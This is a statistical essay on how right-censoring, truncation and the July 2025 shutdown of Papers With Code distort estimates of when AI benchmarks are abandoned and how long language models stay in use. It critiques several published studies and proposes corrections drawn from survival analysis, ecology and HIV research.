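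The size of the cutoff effect is easy to calculate for an invented register in which no benchmark ever ends. Suppose each benchmark receives results at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in a window of *w* years is

*P(no results) = exp(−rw)*

With one result a year, 37% of these live benchmarks have no result in the final year of the record, and 61% have none in the final half-year. With two results a year, about 86% have their last result in the final year and 12% in the year before. An analyst who treats the last result as the date of death will therefore find deaths clustered at the end of the record, although none occurred.

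The next table applies the disbanded rule to benchmarks that launched long ago and receive one result a year. It has two columns because the paper's authors downloaded the register on 30 July 2022 but describe the scores they extracted as running to mid-2021.

| First year of unbroken silence | Record ends mid-2021 | Record ends mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5% | 2% |
| 2020 | 14% | 5% |
| 2021 | 38% | 14% |

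In both columns, each year has 2.7 times as many "disbanded" benchmarks as the year before. The real map also rises towards 2021. Researchers surely abandoned many benchmarks, but the rise alone is not evidence of a wave of abandonment.

A simple check is to cut the data off a year earlier and reclassify the benchmarks. If the peak also moves back a year, the cutoff is causing it. A real wave of abandonment in 2021 would stay in 2021 when later data are added.

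The false deaths also make the hazard appear to rise with age. Suppose all the benchmarks launched five years before the end of the record and receive results at random, averaging one a year. If the analyst counts those with no result in the final year as having ended at their last result, the estimated hazard is 3% in the second year of life, 9% in the third and 27% in the fourth. This rise comes entirely from counting silence in the final year as death.

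An incomplete register makes this error more common because missing results lengthen the silences. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers from a set of 7,595 and found 14 that reported a new best score, which suggests about 291 in the whole set. Papers With Code included 95 such papers, about a third of that estimate. If it recorded a third of all results, a benchmark with three results a year in the literature would have one a year in the register, and its chance of a silent final year would rise from 5% to 37%. The one-third figure is rough because it rests on only 14 papers.

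Popularity also affects how often a live benchmark goes silent. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets whose first results date from 2018. The popular ones had a median of 14 papers each and the unpopular ones had two, which over roughly four years is 3.5 papers a year and one every two years. At those rates, 3% of live popular datasets would have no papers in the final year, compared with 61% of live unpopular ones. A disbanded class defined by silence will therefore contain mostly obscure benchmarks, whether or not they have been abandoned.

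### Why every trajectory ends at 100%

The end of the record also affects how the study measures progress. Ott and colleagues wanted to compare benchmarks with very different metrics, so they expressed each new record as a share of the total improvement on that benchmark:

*rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)*

Here *Rᵢ* is the new record, *Rᵢ₋₁* the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the last record in the data. The shares on every benchmark add up to 100%, so every benchmark appears to have completed its progress by the end of the data.

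Two invented accuracy tests show the difficulty. On the first, the record rises from 50% to 88% and then to 90%, close to the ceiling. On the second, it rises from 10% to 29% and then to 30%, with most of the test still unsolved. Both records make 95% of their total improvement in the first step and 5% in the second, so both tests look saturated. If a model then scores 80% on the second test, the three steps account for 27%, 1% and 71% of the total improvement, and the same history looks like a long stall followed by a breakthrough.

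The same caution applies to the 378 curves that rise early and then flatten. Their "ceiling" is the highest result in the data, which may be far below the highest possible score. Ott and colleagues describe this pattern as saturation or stagnation, and list a lack of research interest among its possible causes.

A ceiling set independently of the recorded results would distinguish the two tests. Later results have closed 80% of the gap between the first result and a perfect score on the first test, but only 22% on the second. True ceilings are rarely known. The method of Ott and colleagues works for thousands of benchmarks without them, but it can't show how much progress remains on any benchmark.

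### Requiring a silent gap

One way to reduce false deaths is to require a minimum silence, *G*. The analyst counts a benchmark as ended only if at least *G* months have passed without a result, and dates its end to the last result. A benchmark whose last result falls in the final *G* months of the record cannot yet meet this requirement, so the analyst must also move the censoring date back by *G* months.

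For three benchmarks that launched together, with a 48-month record and a 12-month gap, the coding is:

| Last result | Silence by month 48 | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Month 20 | 28 months | Ended at month 20 |
| Month 40 | 8 months | Censored at month 36 |
| Month 47 | 1 month | Censored at month 36 |

If the analyst censored the last two at month 48 instead, both would stay in the risk set for a year in which the rule makes an ending impossible. The hazard for that year would be zero, and the survival curve would be too high.

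Moving the censoring date reduces the number of false endings but doesn't remove them all. With two results a year and a one-year gap, 14% of live benchmarks still count as ended, and most of those endings fall in the year just before the new censoring date. A two-year gap cuts that share to 2%.

In general, the false share is exp(−*rG*), so keeping it to 5% requires a gap of about 3/*r* years. That is 18 months for a benchmark with two results a year and six years for one with a result every two years, so no single gap suits a register that contains both.

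Deaths still pile up near the end of the record because a later result can show that a benchmark survived an old silence, but the record ends too soon to show this for a recent one. An analyst can treat early and late silences alike by counting the first silence of length *G* as the end, even if results resumed afterwards. However, every pause of that length then counts as a death. With two results a year, a benchmark that never dies would appear to last 2.2 years on average under a one-year gap and about 25 years under a two-year gap. Anyone using this rule should therefore report lifetime estimates for several values of *G*.

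HIV clinics face the same choice when patients stop attending. *Loss to Followup in HIV-Infected Patients from Asia-Pacific Region* compares cutoffs by the share of lost patients they identify (sensitivity) and the share of other patients they correctly don't count as lost (specificity). A 10-day cutoff has a sensitivity of 99.7% but a specificity of only 17%. The best-performing cutoff, 180 days, has a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 92.3%. A 300-day cutoff raises specificity to 97% but lowers sensitivity to 82%. Performance hardly changes between 160 and 210 days.

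An analyst could choose a gap for benchmarks in the same way, by cutting an old register at an earlier date, applying several candidate gaps, and checking the later results to see which silent benchmarks came back. Many may return. In a South African treatment programme, *Not All Are Lost* found that 40% of the 3,194 patients who missed laboratory visits had resumed care by 12 months.

A record can also go silent because the activity has moved. *Loss to Clinic and Five-Year Mortality among HIV-Infected Antiretroviral Therapy Initiators* counts patients as lost after a 12-month gap in care, then repeats the analysis with gaps of 6 and 18 months. The researchers had death records for all patients, including those who had left. With gaps of 6, 12 and 18 months, the lost patients' five-year risk of death was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 times that of patients who stayed, and none of these differences was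 statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the lost patients were probably still receiving care. Similarly, a benchmark with no new results on one leaderboard may still be getting them on another.

### The sighting-record test

Biologists have a similar problem with rare species, since nobody sees the last animal die. For a long time they used fixed rules, such as declaring a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. In *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024) review the statistical tests that have largely replaced such rules in the research literature. They credit the simplest test to Andrew Solow, who published it in 1993.

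The test asks how surprising the current silence would be if the species still existed. Suppose observers made *n* sightings in a period of length *T*, the last of them at time *tₙ*. If the species is still there and sightings occur at a constant rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The chance that one falls before *tₙ* is *tₙ/T*, so the chance that all *n* do is

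*p = (tₙ/T)ⁿ*

Each published result on a benchmark counts as a sighting. If a benchmark has ten results, the last at month 30, then *p* is 0.16 at month 36 and 0.009 at month 48. Six months without a new result is unremarkable, but eighteen would be rare for a benchmark still in use.

Unlike a fixed gap, the test adapts to each benchmark's reporting rate. The next table shows how long a benchmark with its last result at month 30 must go without a new result before *p* falls to 0.05.

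| Results by month 30 | Silence needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51 months |
| 5 | 25 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 20 | 5 months |

McCrea and colleagues explain that if the first sighting sets the start of the period, the analyst must leave it out of *n*. This will often apply to benchmarks, because the papers that introduce them usually include some results. If the ten results include one from the launch paper, *n* is nine, and the two values of *p* become 0.19 and 0.015.

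About half the benchmarks in Papers With Code have results at no more than two points in time, so that correction, which sets aside the first, leaves them with at most one sighting. If a benchmark's two results came a year apart, it would need another 19 years of silence to reach *p* = 0.05. The test isn't useful for these benchmarks, so an analyst should treat their status as unknown.

The test also assumes that sightings are independent, and results from the same source may not be. McCrea and colleagues say several sightings on one date at one place could count as a single sighting. By the same reasoning, a paper that tests six models on a benchmark should count once. If the ten results came from only four papers, *p* at month 48 would be 0.15 instead of 0.009.

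Even when all the assumptions hold, a 5% threshold will flag about 50 of every 1,000 live benchmarks as dead. That error rate may be acceptable in a survival estimate, but a flag is a poor basis for declaring a particular benchmark dead.

### If results arrive more slowly over time

The constant rate is the assumption most likely to fail. In *Missing and presumed lost*, Smith and Solow (2011) use the Caribbean monk seal to show how much the result depends on it. The seal's modern record consists of sightings in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Time is measured from the first sighting, which leaves four in the calculation. With a constant rate, *p* in 2011 was (37/96)⁴ = 0.022, which points to extinction. If sightings had been declining exponentially, *p* was 0.17, even after almost 60 years without a sighting. They add that the record gives no evidence of a decline before 1952.

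The version of the test that allows for an exponential decline uses all the sighting times through their sum, *s*:

*p = F(tₙ)/F(T)*, where *F(x) = 1 − Σ (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ C(n,i) (1 − ix/s)ⁿ⁻¹*

The sum runs from *i* = 1 to the whole-number part of *s/x*, and *C(n,i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*.

If the ten invented results came every three months, this version gives *p* = 0.05 at month 48. If they came at months 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 18, 23 and 30, it gives *p* = 0.41, because results were already slowing down and a long silence is unsurprising. The constant-rate test gives *p* = 0.009 in both cases because it uses only the number of results and the date of the last one.

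Data from real benchmarks can partly show whether results slow down like that. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) examined 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, using Papers With Code data up to November 2021. They found that successive improvements get smaller. On their fitted curve, the tenth improvement is about a quarter the size of the first, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of error rate to success rate).

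Erdil and Sevilla describe the time between records as constant or, at most, growing linearly. They contrast this with a model in which researchers make random attempts at a steady pace. Under that model, records would get much harder to beat, and each gap would be about *e* (2.7) times as long as the one before. They say the data clearly rule this out, but they judge by inspecting the series and don't run a formal test.

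The table applies these three patterns to the benchmark with ten results by month 30. The calculations assume that waiting times follow an exponential distribution whose mean is the expected wait.

| Growth in the gaps | Expected wait for the next result | Chance of at least 18 silent months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.2% |
| Straight line | 6 months | 5% |
| *e* times longer each time | 52 months | 71% |

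Erdil and Sevilla's evidence favours the first two rows. If those rows are right, 18 months of silence would be fairly unusual for a benchmark like this one, though the constant-rate test may overstate how unusual.

The data may also understate the slowdown. They include a gap between records only if the second record came before November 2021. If a benchmark had a new record in 2019 and not another until 2023, the data omit that four-year gap. Long gaps are therefore under-represented. This is called right truncation, and it also made COVID-19 incubation periods look too short.

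The test should also use every reported result, not only record scores. Once a model has scored 99%, new records become almost impossible, but researchers may go on reporting scores for years, and a test based only on records would wrongly classify the saturated benchmark as abandoned.

### When the register itself stops

Smith and Solow explain that the sighting rate depends on how many animals there are and how much effort goes into looking. A sighting rate of zero means the species is extinct unless effort has fallen to zero, as it did for Papers With Code.

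*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) dates the disappearance of Papers with Code to mid-2025 and says that its historical benchmark tables and leaderboards cannot be fully recovered. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* says that Meta, which owned the platform, retired it that month, with the public shutdown around 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA runs a competing leaderboard, so it has an interest in presenting the old one as gone, but the two accounts agree on the timing. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

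Much of the data is still available in the official download. A Hugging Face user called christopher also keeps a public copy with files from the end of July. According to Coursera, an online course provider, both archives are static, so neither includes results published since July 2025.

Suppose an analyst downloads one of these archives in November 2026 and counts a benchmark as ended after 12 months without a result. No benchmark in the archive has had a result for about 16 months, so all of them count as ended. If the live benchmarks had been receiving two results a year, about 86% of them would have an end date in the year before the closure. The analyst would mistake the closure of one website for the collapse of almost the whole field in 2024 and 2025.

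The sighting-record test fails in the same way. Suppose a benchmark launched in July 2020 and had received 20 further results by July 2025, the last just before the closure. Counting time up to November 2026 gives *p* = (60/76)²⁰ = 0.009, so the benchmark looks dead. Counting only up to the closure gives *p* = 1, because the last result came at the end of the recorded period.

The record in these archives ends no later than July 2025, regardless of when they were downloaded or analyzed. With a 12-month silent gap, the analyst would censor the remaining benchmarks in July 2024 at the latest.

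Even July 2025 may be too late if contributors had drifted away before the site closed. In that case, the total number of results added each month would have fallen, with thousands of unrelated benchmarks slowing together. McCrea and colleagues describe McCarthy's version of the test, which allows for changes in collecting effort. A simple way to apply it is to replace calendar time with the total number of results in the register. If additions across the register halved after month 30, the 18 silent months in the earlier example would count as nine, and *p* would rise from 0.009 to 0.07.

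When a register goes silent, the best check on whether a benchmark is still in use is the literature, because researchers keep publishing results after a leaderboard closes. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. Graph machine learning deals with networks, such as molecules or linked web pages. An older group of datasets that includes Texas, Cornell and Squirrel was still in wide use. Of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five dataset groups tracked, 42.4% reported results on this older group. The method also misses some papers, because it covers only those with source files on a preprint server, which hosts about 80% of papers from three major conferences.

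But results in new papers show only that researchers still use a benchmark. Ritzert considers these older datasets unsuitable for measuring progress in graph learning. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, the best known score from a plain neural network that ignores the graph beats every graph method in the paper. Any rule based on silence would still count Cornell as alive, because new papers report results on it.

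## Model lifespans measured by use

Popular AI models leave a denser record than most benchmarks, because hundreds of papers a year can report using them. An analyst can therefore define the end of a model's useful life as the point when its use has fallen well below its peak, rather than infer it from a lack of reports. Some people may never stop using the model.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures lifespans this way for 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and GPT-4. The sample is limited to models with at least three years of observed use, so it excludes any that scientists dropped after a year.

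Many papers cite a model only as background, so citations alone don't measure use. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, to classify each citation from the surrounding sentences, according to whether the citing researchers had run the cited model, retrained it or only mentioned it. Of 108,514 citing papers, 22,504 were counted as using a cited model. Trišović then corrected the counts for misclassified papers and weighted them to account for papers without accessible full text. The annual counts run through the end of 2025.

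### Time to peak and time above half

For each model, Trišović divides every annual count by the highest one, so that the best year scores 1, and fits a parabola:

*use(τ) = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²*

Here *τ* is the model's age in years, and a negative *β₂* means that use rises and then falls. The fitted peak comes at age −*β₁*/(2*β₂*), which is the model's time to peak. The lifespan is the time the parabola spends above half its own maximum. If that maximum is *P*, then

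*lifespan = 2√(P / (2|β₂|))*

so a more sharply curved parabola gives a shorter lifespan. Because the threshold depends on each model's own peak, a niche model and a famous one count equally. Trišović notes that an absolute measure, such as the number of years with at least *k* papers using the model, could lead to different conclusions.

Some models had not finished rising or falling by the end of 2025. Trišović describes those still rising as right-censored but drops them instead of keeping them in the analysis. The paper's classification table has three such models, four whose fitted curve has no peak inside the observed years, and 57 that rise and fall. (These add up to 64, two more than the stated sample.)

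If a model has passed its peak but not yet fallen to half of it, Trišović extends the model's parabola by up to two years beyond the last observation and uses the extension to estimate when its lifespan ends. Trišović then treats this lifespan as complete in the analysis, although part of it is a forecast.

### Later models peak sooner

Trišović also fits one parabola to each launch cohort, with these results:

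| Release year | Models | Years observed | Age at fitted peak | *β₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 years | −0.06 |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 years | −0.08 |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 years | −0.15 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 years | −0.26 |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 years | −0.45 |

For each later release year, individual models have a 27% shorter time to peak (95% interval 24% to 31%) and an approximately 22% shorter lifespan (20% to 24%). If the cohort parabolas have a maximum of 1, the formula gives lifespans of about 5.8 years for the 2019 models and 2.1 years for the 2023 models.

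The paper reports many checks on this result. Time to peak falls faster, by 30% a year, after controlling for model size. Counting each model family once, so that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 count as one case, leaves the two rates at 27% and 21%. A more flexible curve puts every cohort's peak within 0.4 years of the parabola's. Monthly counts also rise and fall, but the peak for all cohorts combined comes at 38 months instead of 43.

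Two other checks deal more directly with models whose lifespans are incomplete. Trišović varied the threshold from 30% to 70% of the peak, and lifespans still shrank by 22% to 23% a year. The table for this check lists 49 models, while the main text gives 57. Raising the minimum observable age from two years to three and then four, which removes the newest models, reduced the fall in time to peak from 27% a year to 24% and then 18%. All three figures are statistically significant, and Trišović argues that the fall would have shrunk towards zero if it were an artefact of censoring.

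### When the peak may still lie ahead

A lifespan defined by a peak is unusually sensitive to the end of the record, because the peak that sets the threshold may not have happened yet. Suppose the number of papers using an invented model in eight successive quarters is 10, 40, 80, 100, 90, 70, 45 and 30. An analyst counts the quarters in which use was at least half its peak, using whatever record is available at the time:

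| Record ends after | Peak so far | Threshold | Quarters at or above it | Measured lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 3 | 80, in quarter 3 | 40 | 2 and 3 | two quarters |
| Quarter 5 | 100, in quarter 4 | 50 | 3, 4 and 5 | three quarters |
| Quarter 8 | 100, in quarter 4 | 50 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | four quarters |

After quarter 5, use has passed its peak but is still at 90, well above the threshold. Three quarters is therefore a lower bound, as long as use never reaches a new high, and an analyst can treat it as right-censored.

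The figure of two quarters is less meaningful because it includes quarter 2, which counts only while the threshold is still too low and drops out once use reaches 100. A lifespan based on a provisional peak may not even be a lower bound. If use is 50, 60, 60 and 60 over four quarters, then jumps to 200 and falls back to 90, the measured lifespan is four quarters just before the jump and one quarter afterwards.

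Late peaks do happen. LUKE, a model released in 2020, had its highest annual use in Trišović's data in 2025.

### Do the peaks follow the end of the record?

Part of the apparent compression could come from the shorter records of newer models. A parabola fitted to a series that fluctuates without a clear trend will often peak near the middle, and each cohort's fitted peak is within half a year of the midpoint of its observed period. From the oldest cohort to the newest, the peaks are at 4.0, 3.4, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.5 years, and the midpoints are at 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 years.

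The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how large that effect could be. If every fitted peak fell at the midpoint of the observed years, whatever scientists were doing, the same kind of regression on the 57 models would show time to peak shrinking by 19% a year. The figure would be 17% without the 2023 models, and 15% without the 2022 models as well. Because this artefact shrinks slowly as the newest cohorts are dropped, much as Trišović's estimates do, the check on minimum age can't rule it out. However, her estimates are larger at every step, so the artefact would not account for all of the decline.

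The threshold check is weaker still, because it would have come out the same whether or not the lifespans were right. Moving the threshold from 50% to 30% of a parabola's peak multiplies every lifespan by 1.18. This doesn't affect the percentage change per year, except where the limit on extrapolation or the release date cuts a lifespan short.

For the newest models, the estimated lifespan also depends too much on the choice of a parabola. A model released in 2023 has three annual counts, and a parabola can pass exactly through any three points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that test language models, found that GPT-4 was the main model in 581 papers in 2023, 1,354 in 2024 and 1,148 in 2025. The parabola through those counts gives GPT-4 a lifespan of 2.4 years, ending in the last days of 2025, although that year's count was still 85% of the highest.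 It also predicts −37 papers for 2026, when the audit had already found 206 by about the end of the first quarter.

That series comes from a different set of papers, so it doesn't reproduce Trišović's lifespan for GPT-4. It does show that a model's life can count as finished under this method when its use has barely fallen.

A table in Trišović's paper also supports the claim that later models have shorter lives. It compares each older model's use in 2025 with its peak, without fitting a parabola. Six of the 13 models from 2019 were still above half their peak, led by RoBERTa at 79% and GPT-2 at 78%, compared with two of the six from 2020, counting LUKE, and two of the eight from 2021. If lifespans had stayed the same, the oldest models should have been the least likely to remain above half, but they were the most likely. Twenty-seven models are too few to be conclusive, and two of the six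 survivors from 2019 are different sizes of the same model, T5.

The decline, if real, may come from a single wave of new models rather than from lifespans shortening steadily from one cohort to the next. Counted from the start of each release year, all five fitted peaks fall between early 2023 and mid-2024. New models in those years could have displaced old and young models together, and the younger ones would have had shorter lives because they started later. Trišović leaves the mechanism open. The direction of the finding is plausible, but these records can't support figures as precise as 27% and 22% a year.

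### Keeping unfinished models in the analysis

One remedy is to require a confirmed decline, for example two successive quarters below half the peak. The invented model would meet this requirement only at the end of quarter 8. This prevents a temporary dip from being counted as the end of a model's life, but it can favor short-lived models, because models without a confirmed decline by the end of the record are left out. Suppose a group of models launched eight quarters before the record ends, and half of them stay above the threshold for four quarters and half for ten. Only the shorter-lived half can have a confirmed decline by then, so the measured average is four quarters, while the average for the whole group is seven. This truncation alone can make lifespans appear to shorten across successive launch cohorts.

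Keeping the unfinished models and treating them as censored is better, but the end of a model's life must then be defined so that later data can't change it. An analyst could measure lifespan from release to the first quarter when use drops below half of the highest count *so far*. In the invented series, that happens in quarter 7. A record that stops after quarter 3 or quarter 5 gives a censored lifespan of three or five quarters, and both are true lower bounds. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can use them the same way it uses unfinished benchmarks.

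A rule based on the highest count so far can end a model's lifespan too early when counts are small. A model used in four papers in its first quarter and one in its second would count as finished, even if hundreds of papers used it a year later. Requiring a minimum peak, say 20 papers in a quarter, avoids most of these errors, but models that never reach it then have no measured lifespan.

Comparing cohorts over equal follow-up corrects for records of different lengths. For example, an analyst could take only each model's first three calendar years and check whether its use fell between the second and the third. On Trišović's fitted curves, use of the 2019 models was still rising at that age and use of the 2023 models was already falling, so the comparison would probably confirm that newer models peak sooner. It can't measure lifespans longer than three years, and it doesn't remove calendar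 effects, because the 2019 models' first three years came before ChatGPT was released.

### Papers record past use

Publication dates add another problem, because researchers run a model months before their paper appears. Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could check said when the experiments took place. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried separate delays for different fields, based on earlier studies: 97 days for scientific reasoning, 155 for coding, 189 for medicine and 231 for education.

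These delays are medians, measured from submission to publication. They leave out the time between running the experiments and submitting the paper, so the full delay is usually longer.

The main result in *Frontier Lag* depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. The audit measures the capability gap between the model a paper tested and the best one available at the time, in points on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The median gap is 14.8 points if testing took place on publication day, 10.5 with a 180-day delay and 3.8 with a 365-day delay. A longer delay places the test earlier, when fewer better models were available.

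The effect of publication delay on a measured lifespan depends on how the analyst dates each use. Trišović counts papers by year of publication, so a constant delay between use and publication moves the whole curve later without changing its width. Lifespans stay the same, but times to peak become too long. With a half-year delay, measured peaks at 4.0 and 1.5 years would correspond to peaks in actual use at 3.5 and 1.0 years. Trišović would then be understating the proportional difference between the cohorts.

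Counts by publication date can still be too low for the most recent months if the database is slow to add papers. Trišović used a copy of the Semantic Scholar database from February 2026, which may be missing some papers from late 2025. Any missing papers would make every model's use in 2025 look lower, and so make a decline look more certain.

Dating each paper by its submission instead gets closer to the actual use, but it makes the latest counts much too low because most papers submitted in the final months haven't appeared yet. The table shows how much of a constant level of use would be visible at the end of the record, assuming that delays follow an exponential distribution with the medians from *Frontier Lag*. Real delays are probably less spread out.

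| Quarter of submission | Scientific reasoning (97 days) | Default (180 days) | Education (231 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the record | 27% | 16% | 13% |
| One earlier | 62% | 41% | 33% |
| Two earlier | 80% | 58% | 49% |
| Three earlier | 90% | 71% | 62% |

With the default delay, a model in steady use would seem to fall below half its peak in the last two quarters, or in the last three in education. An analyst can correct for this by ending the record a year or more earlier, or by dividing each recent count by the share of papers expected to have appeared. Dividing is risky for the last quarter, because it would turn 16 papers into 100 and a chance difference of four papers into 25.

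Delay also differs from the age of the models that researchers choose to study. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical papers and measured the time between each paper's publication and the release of the newest model it named. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026. Papers naming GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT had a median lag of eight quarters, so these models continued to appear in medical papers long after their release.

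The typical randomised trial tested a model that was seven quarters old, while the typical preprint tested one that was a single quarter old. This gap appears to come more from the choice of model than from slow research. 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on models whose developers were still releasing new versions, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found almost no difference between trials and other studies, though this group included only 22 trials. Subtracting a standard publication delay from these lags would therefore not show how long researchers took.

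Whether GPT-4's life had ended by 2026 depends on how the incomplete year is treated. Gringras and Salahshoor found 206 GPT-4 papers for 2026, which is 15% of the 2024 peak and far below the half-peak threshold. But those papers cover only about a quarter of the year, and four times that number would be 61% of the peak, which is above the threshold. GPT-4's share of all the papers in the audit fell from 13.1% in 2025 to 5.3% in 2026, so it was at most 41% of its highest annual value. Shares are less sensitive to an incomplete year because the missing months reduce both the model's count and the total. But a share measures relative use, so it can fall by half while the number of researchers using the model stays the same.

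## Why benchmark lifespans can seem to shrink

Many researchers believe that benchmarks, like the language models in Trišović's study, have shorter useful lives than they used to. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wrote that machine learning models had once taken decades to pass human performance on a benchmark but now routinely did so within a few years. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a tool built on the Dynabench platform, states that benchmarks had been saturating "with increasing speed". In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wrote that most benchmarks now saturate within years or even months.

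They may all be right, but recent lifespans would look shorter even if nothing had changed, because among benchmarks launched a year ago, only those that lasted a year or less have finished lifespans to measure.

### What the Dynabench chart includes

The best-known picture of this trend is a chart in the Dynabench paper. It shows the progress of popular benchmarks over time, with the first score on each set to −1 and human performance set to 0. In 2023 the company Contextual AI published an update by Kiela and three colleagues, *Plotting Progress in AI*, which gives the formula:

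*scaled score = (X − H) / |B − H|*

Here *X* is a model's score, *H* is the human score and *B* is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If humans score 90% and the best baseline scored 60%, a model that scores 80% appears at −0.33. If the best baseline scored only 30%, the same model appears at −0.17. The baseline therefore affects how steep a line looks but not when it reaches zero, so only the date it crosses zero can serve as the end of a lifespan.

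According to Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, the data behind the update run from 1998 to 2023 and cover 12 benchmarks: MNIST (reading handwritten digits), Switchboard (speech recognition), ImageNet, two versions of SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard.

The chart in the update includes unbeaten benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard, where Contextual AI notes that models were still below human level. But anyone who measures lifespans from the points where lines reach zero will leave BIG-Bench Hard out, perhaps without noticing.

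Other hard benchmarks are missing from the 12, including Adversarial NLI, which Kiela and colleagues themselves discuss. It tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using examples written to fool them. The best models could not exceed 50% on its later rounds, and GPT-3 barely beat random guessing when given only a few examples.

The chart seems to select benchmarks by popularity, which may favour different kinds of benchmarks depending on their age. A test from the 1990s was more likely to still be famous in 2021 if models had taken years to solve it, while a recent test can become famous because models solved it quickly.

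The language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE show why the missing benchmarks matter. Models saturated GLUE within a year, and they saturated its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster, although it was meant to last longer. If benchmark lifespans still averaged 15 years with a constant hazard, about 6% of benchmarks would end in their first year, so we would expect about two such endings from 30 launches. We therefore can't judge whether two is a lot without knowing how many comparable benchmarks launched at the time.

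### A collapse with no change in lifespans

The size of the distortion is easy to derive if lifespans are exponential with mean *m*, which is the constant-hazard case. Suppose an analyst lists only benchmarks that have ended. In a launch cohort of age *a*, every listed lifespan must be *a* or less. The average of the listed lifespans is

*E[T | T ≤ a] = ∫₀ᵃ (t/m) exp(−t/m) dt / (1 − exp(−a/m))*

Integration by parts turns the numerator into *m(1 − exp(−a/m)) − a·exp(−a/m)*, so

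*E[T | T ≤ a] = m − a·exp(−a/m) / (1 − exp(−a/m))*

The next table applies this formula to four invented cohorts, each with a true average lifespan of 36 months.

| Age of cohort | Share that has ended | Average of the ended lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 96% | 31.6 months |
| 60 months | 81% | 22.0 months |
| 24 months | 49% | 10.7 months |
| 12 months | 28% | 5.7 months |

Leaving out the benchmarks that are still running causes the whole apparent decline in lifespan, which is about 17% per launch year. With those benchmarks left out, the newest ones seem to last less than a fifth as long as those launched nine years earlier.

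For a young cohort, the average depends almost entirely on the cohort's age. It is always slightly under half that age, because early and late endings are almost equally common within such a short window. The 12-month-old cohort would average 5.3 months if the true mean were 18 months, and 5.8 if it were 72. The analyst could even miss a large increase in lifespans. If the true mean had doubled from 24 months in the oldest cohort to 48 in the newest, the listed averages would still fall from 23.2 months to 5.8.

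Seaman and colleagues describe the same false decline in the time from first symptoms to death among people who died of COVID-19, when deaths are grouped by date of first symptoms. In their sample of 304 deaths, the average was 7.1 days. When they fitted gamma distributions that allowed for the truncation, they estimated means of 19 to 36 days. The highest estimates relied on an assumed epidemic growth rate that fitted the data poorly, but even 19 days is well over twice the uncorrected average.

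Truncation also affects an average over all cohorts. Charniga and colleagues explain that its effect on observed delays is largest while an epidemic is growing, because many cases are recent and the recent cases with long delays are still missing. The number of new benchmarks can grow in the same way. If launches have been growing at a constant rate *g* for a long time and the true mean lifespan is *m*, the average lifespan of benchmarks that have ended is *m/(1 + gm)*. With a true mean of 36 months, this average is 17.6 months if launches double every two years and 11.7 months if they double every year. The average therefore falls when researchers start producing benchmarks faster, even if new benchmarks last as long as old ones.

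### Putting the running benchmarks back

The best correction is to include every benchmark from its launch and treat those still running as censored. If the hazard is constant, the estimate of the mean lifespan is very simple:

*estimated mean = total time observed / number of events*

Suppose 1,000 benchmarks launched 12 months ago with a true mean lifespan of 36 months. About 283 have ended, after an average of 5.7 months, and 717 are still running at 12 months. Together, the 1,000 benchmarks have run for about 10,200 months. Dividing that total by the 283 that ended gives an estimated mean lifespan of about 36 months, even though no benchmark in the cohort is older than 12 months.

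Real cohorts are much smaller. With 20 benchmarks, about six would have ended, and the standard error of the estimated mean would be around 15 months. The estimate also assumes that the hazard stays constant at ages none of these benchmarks has reached. A Kaplan–Meier curve for each cohort avoids that assumption, but the newest cohort's curve stops at 12 months, with about 72% of its benchmarks still running, so it has no median.

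Research on software shows that leaving out unfinished lifetimes can change a regression's results. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied how long lines of code last in 120 projects. In one sample, about three quarters of the lines were still in place when observation ended. Only one of 15 predictors was significant in a regression on the removed lines, compared with six in a survival model of all the lines. Expression statements, one type of line, had a 26% higher removal rate in the survival model but appeared to last 77% longer in the regression, although that reversal was not statistically significant.

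Counting unfinished lives as ended did no better. It ranked lines by risk less accurately than either of the other methods.

### Comparing benchmarks at the same age

A simpler method is to compare the share of benchmarks in each launch cohort that had ended by a fixed age, such as 12 months. This share is 28% in all four invented cohorts, as it should be. If the mean lifespan really fell from 36 to 18 months, the share would rise to 49%.

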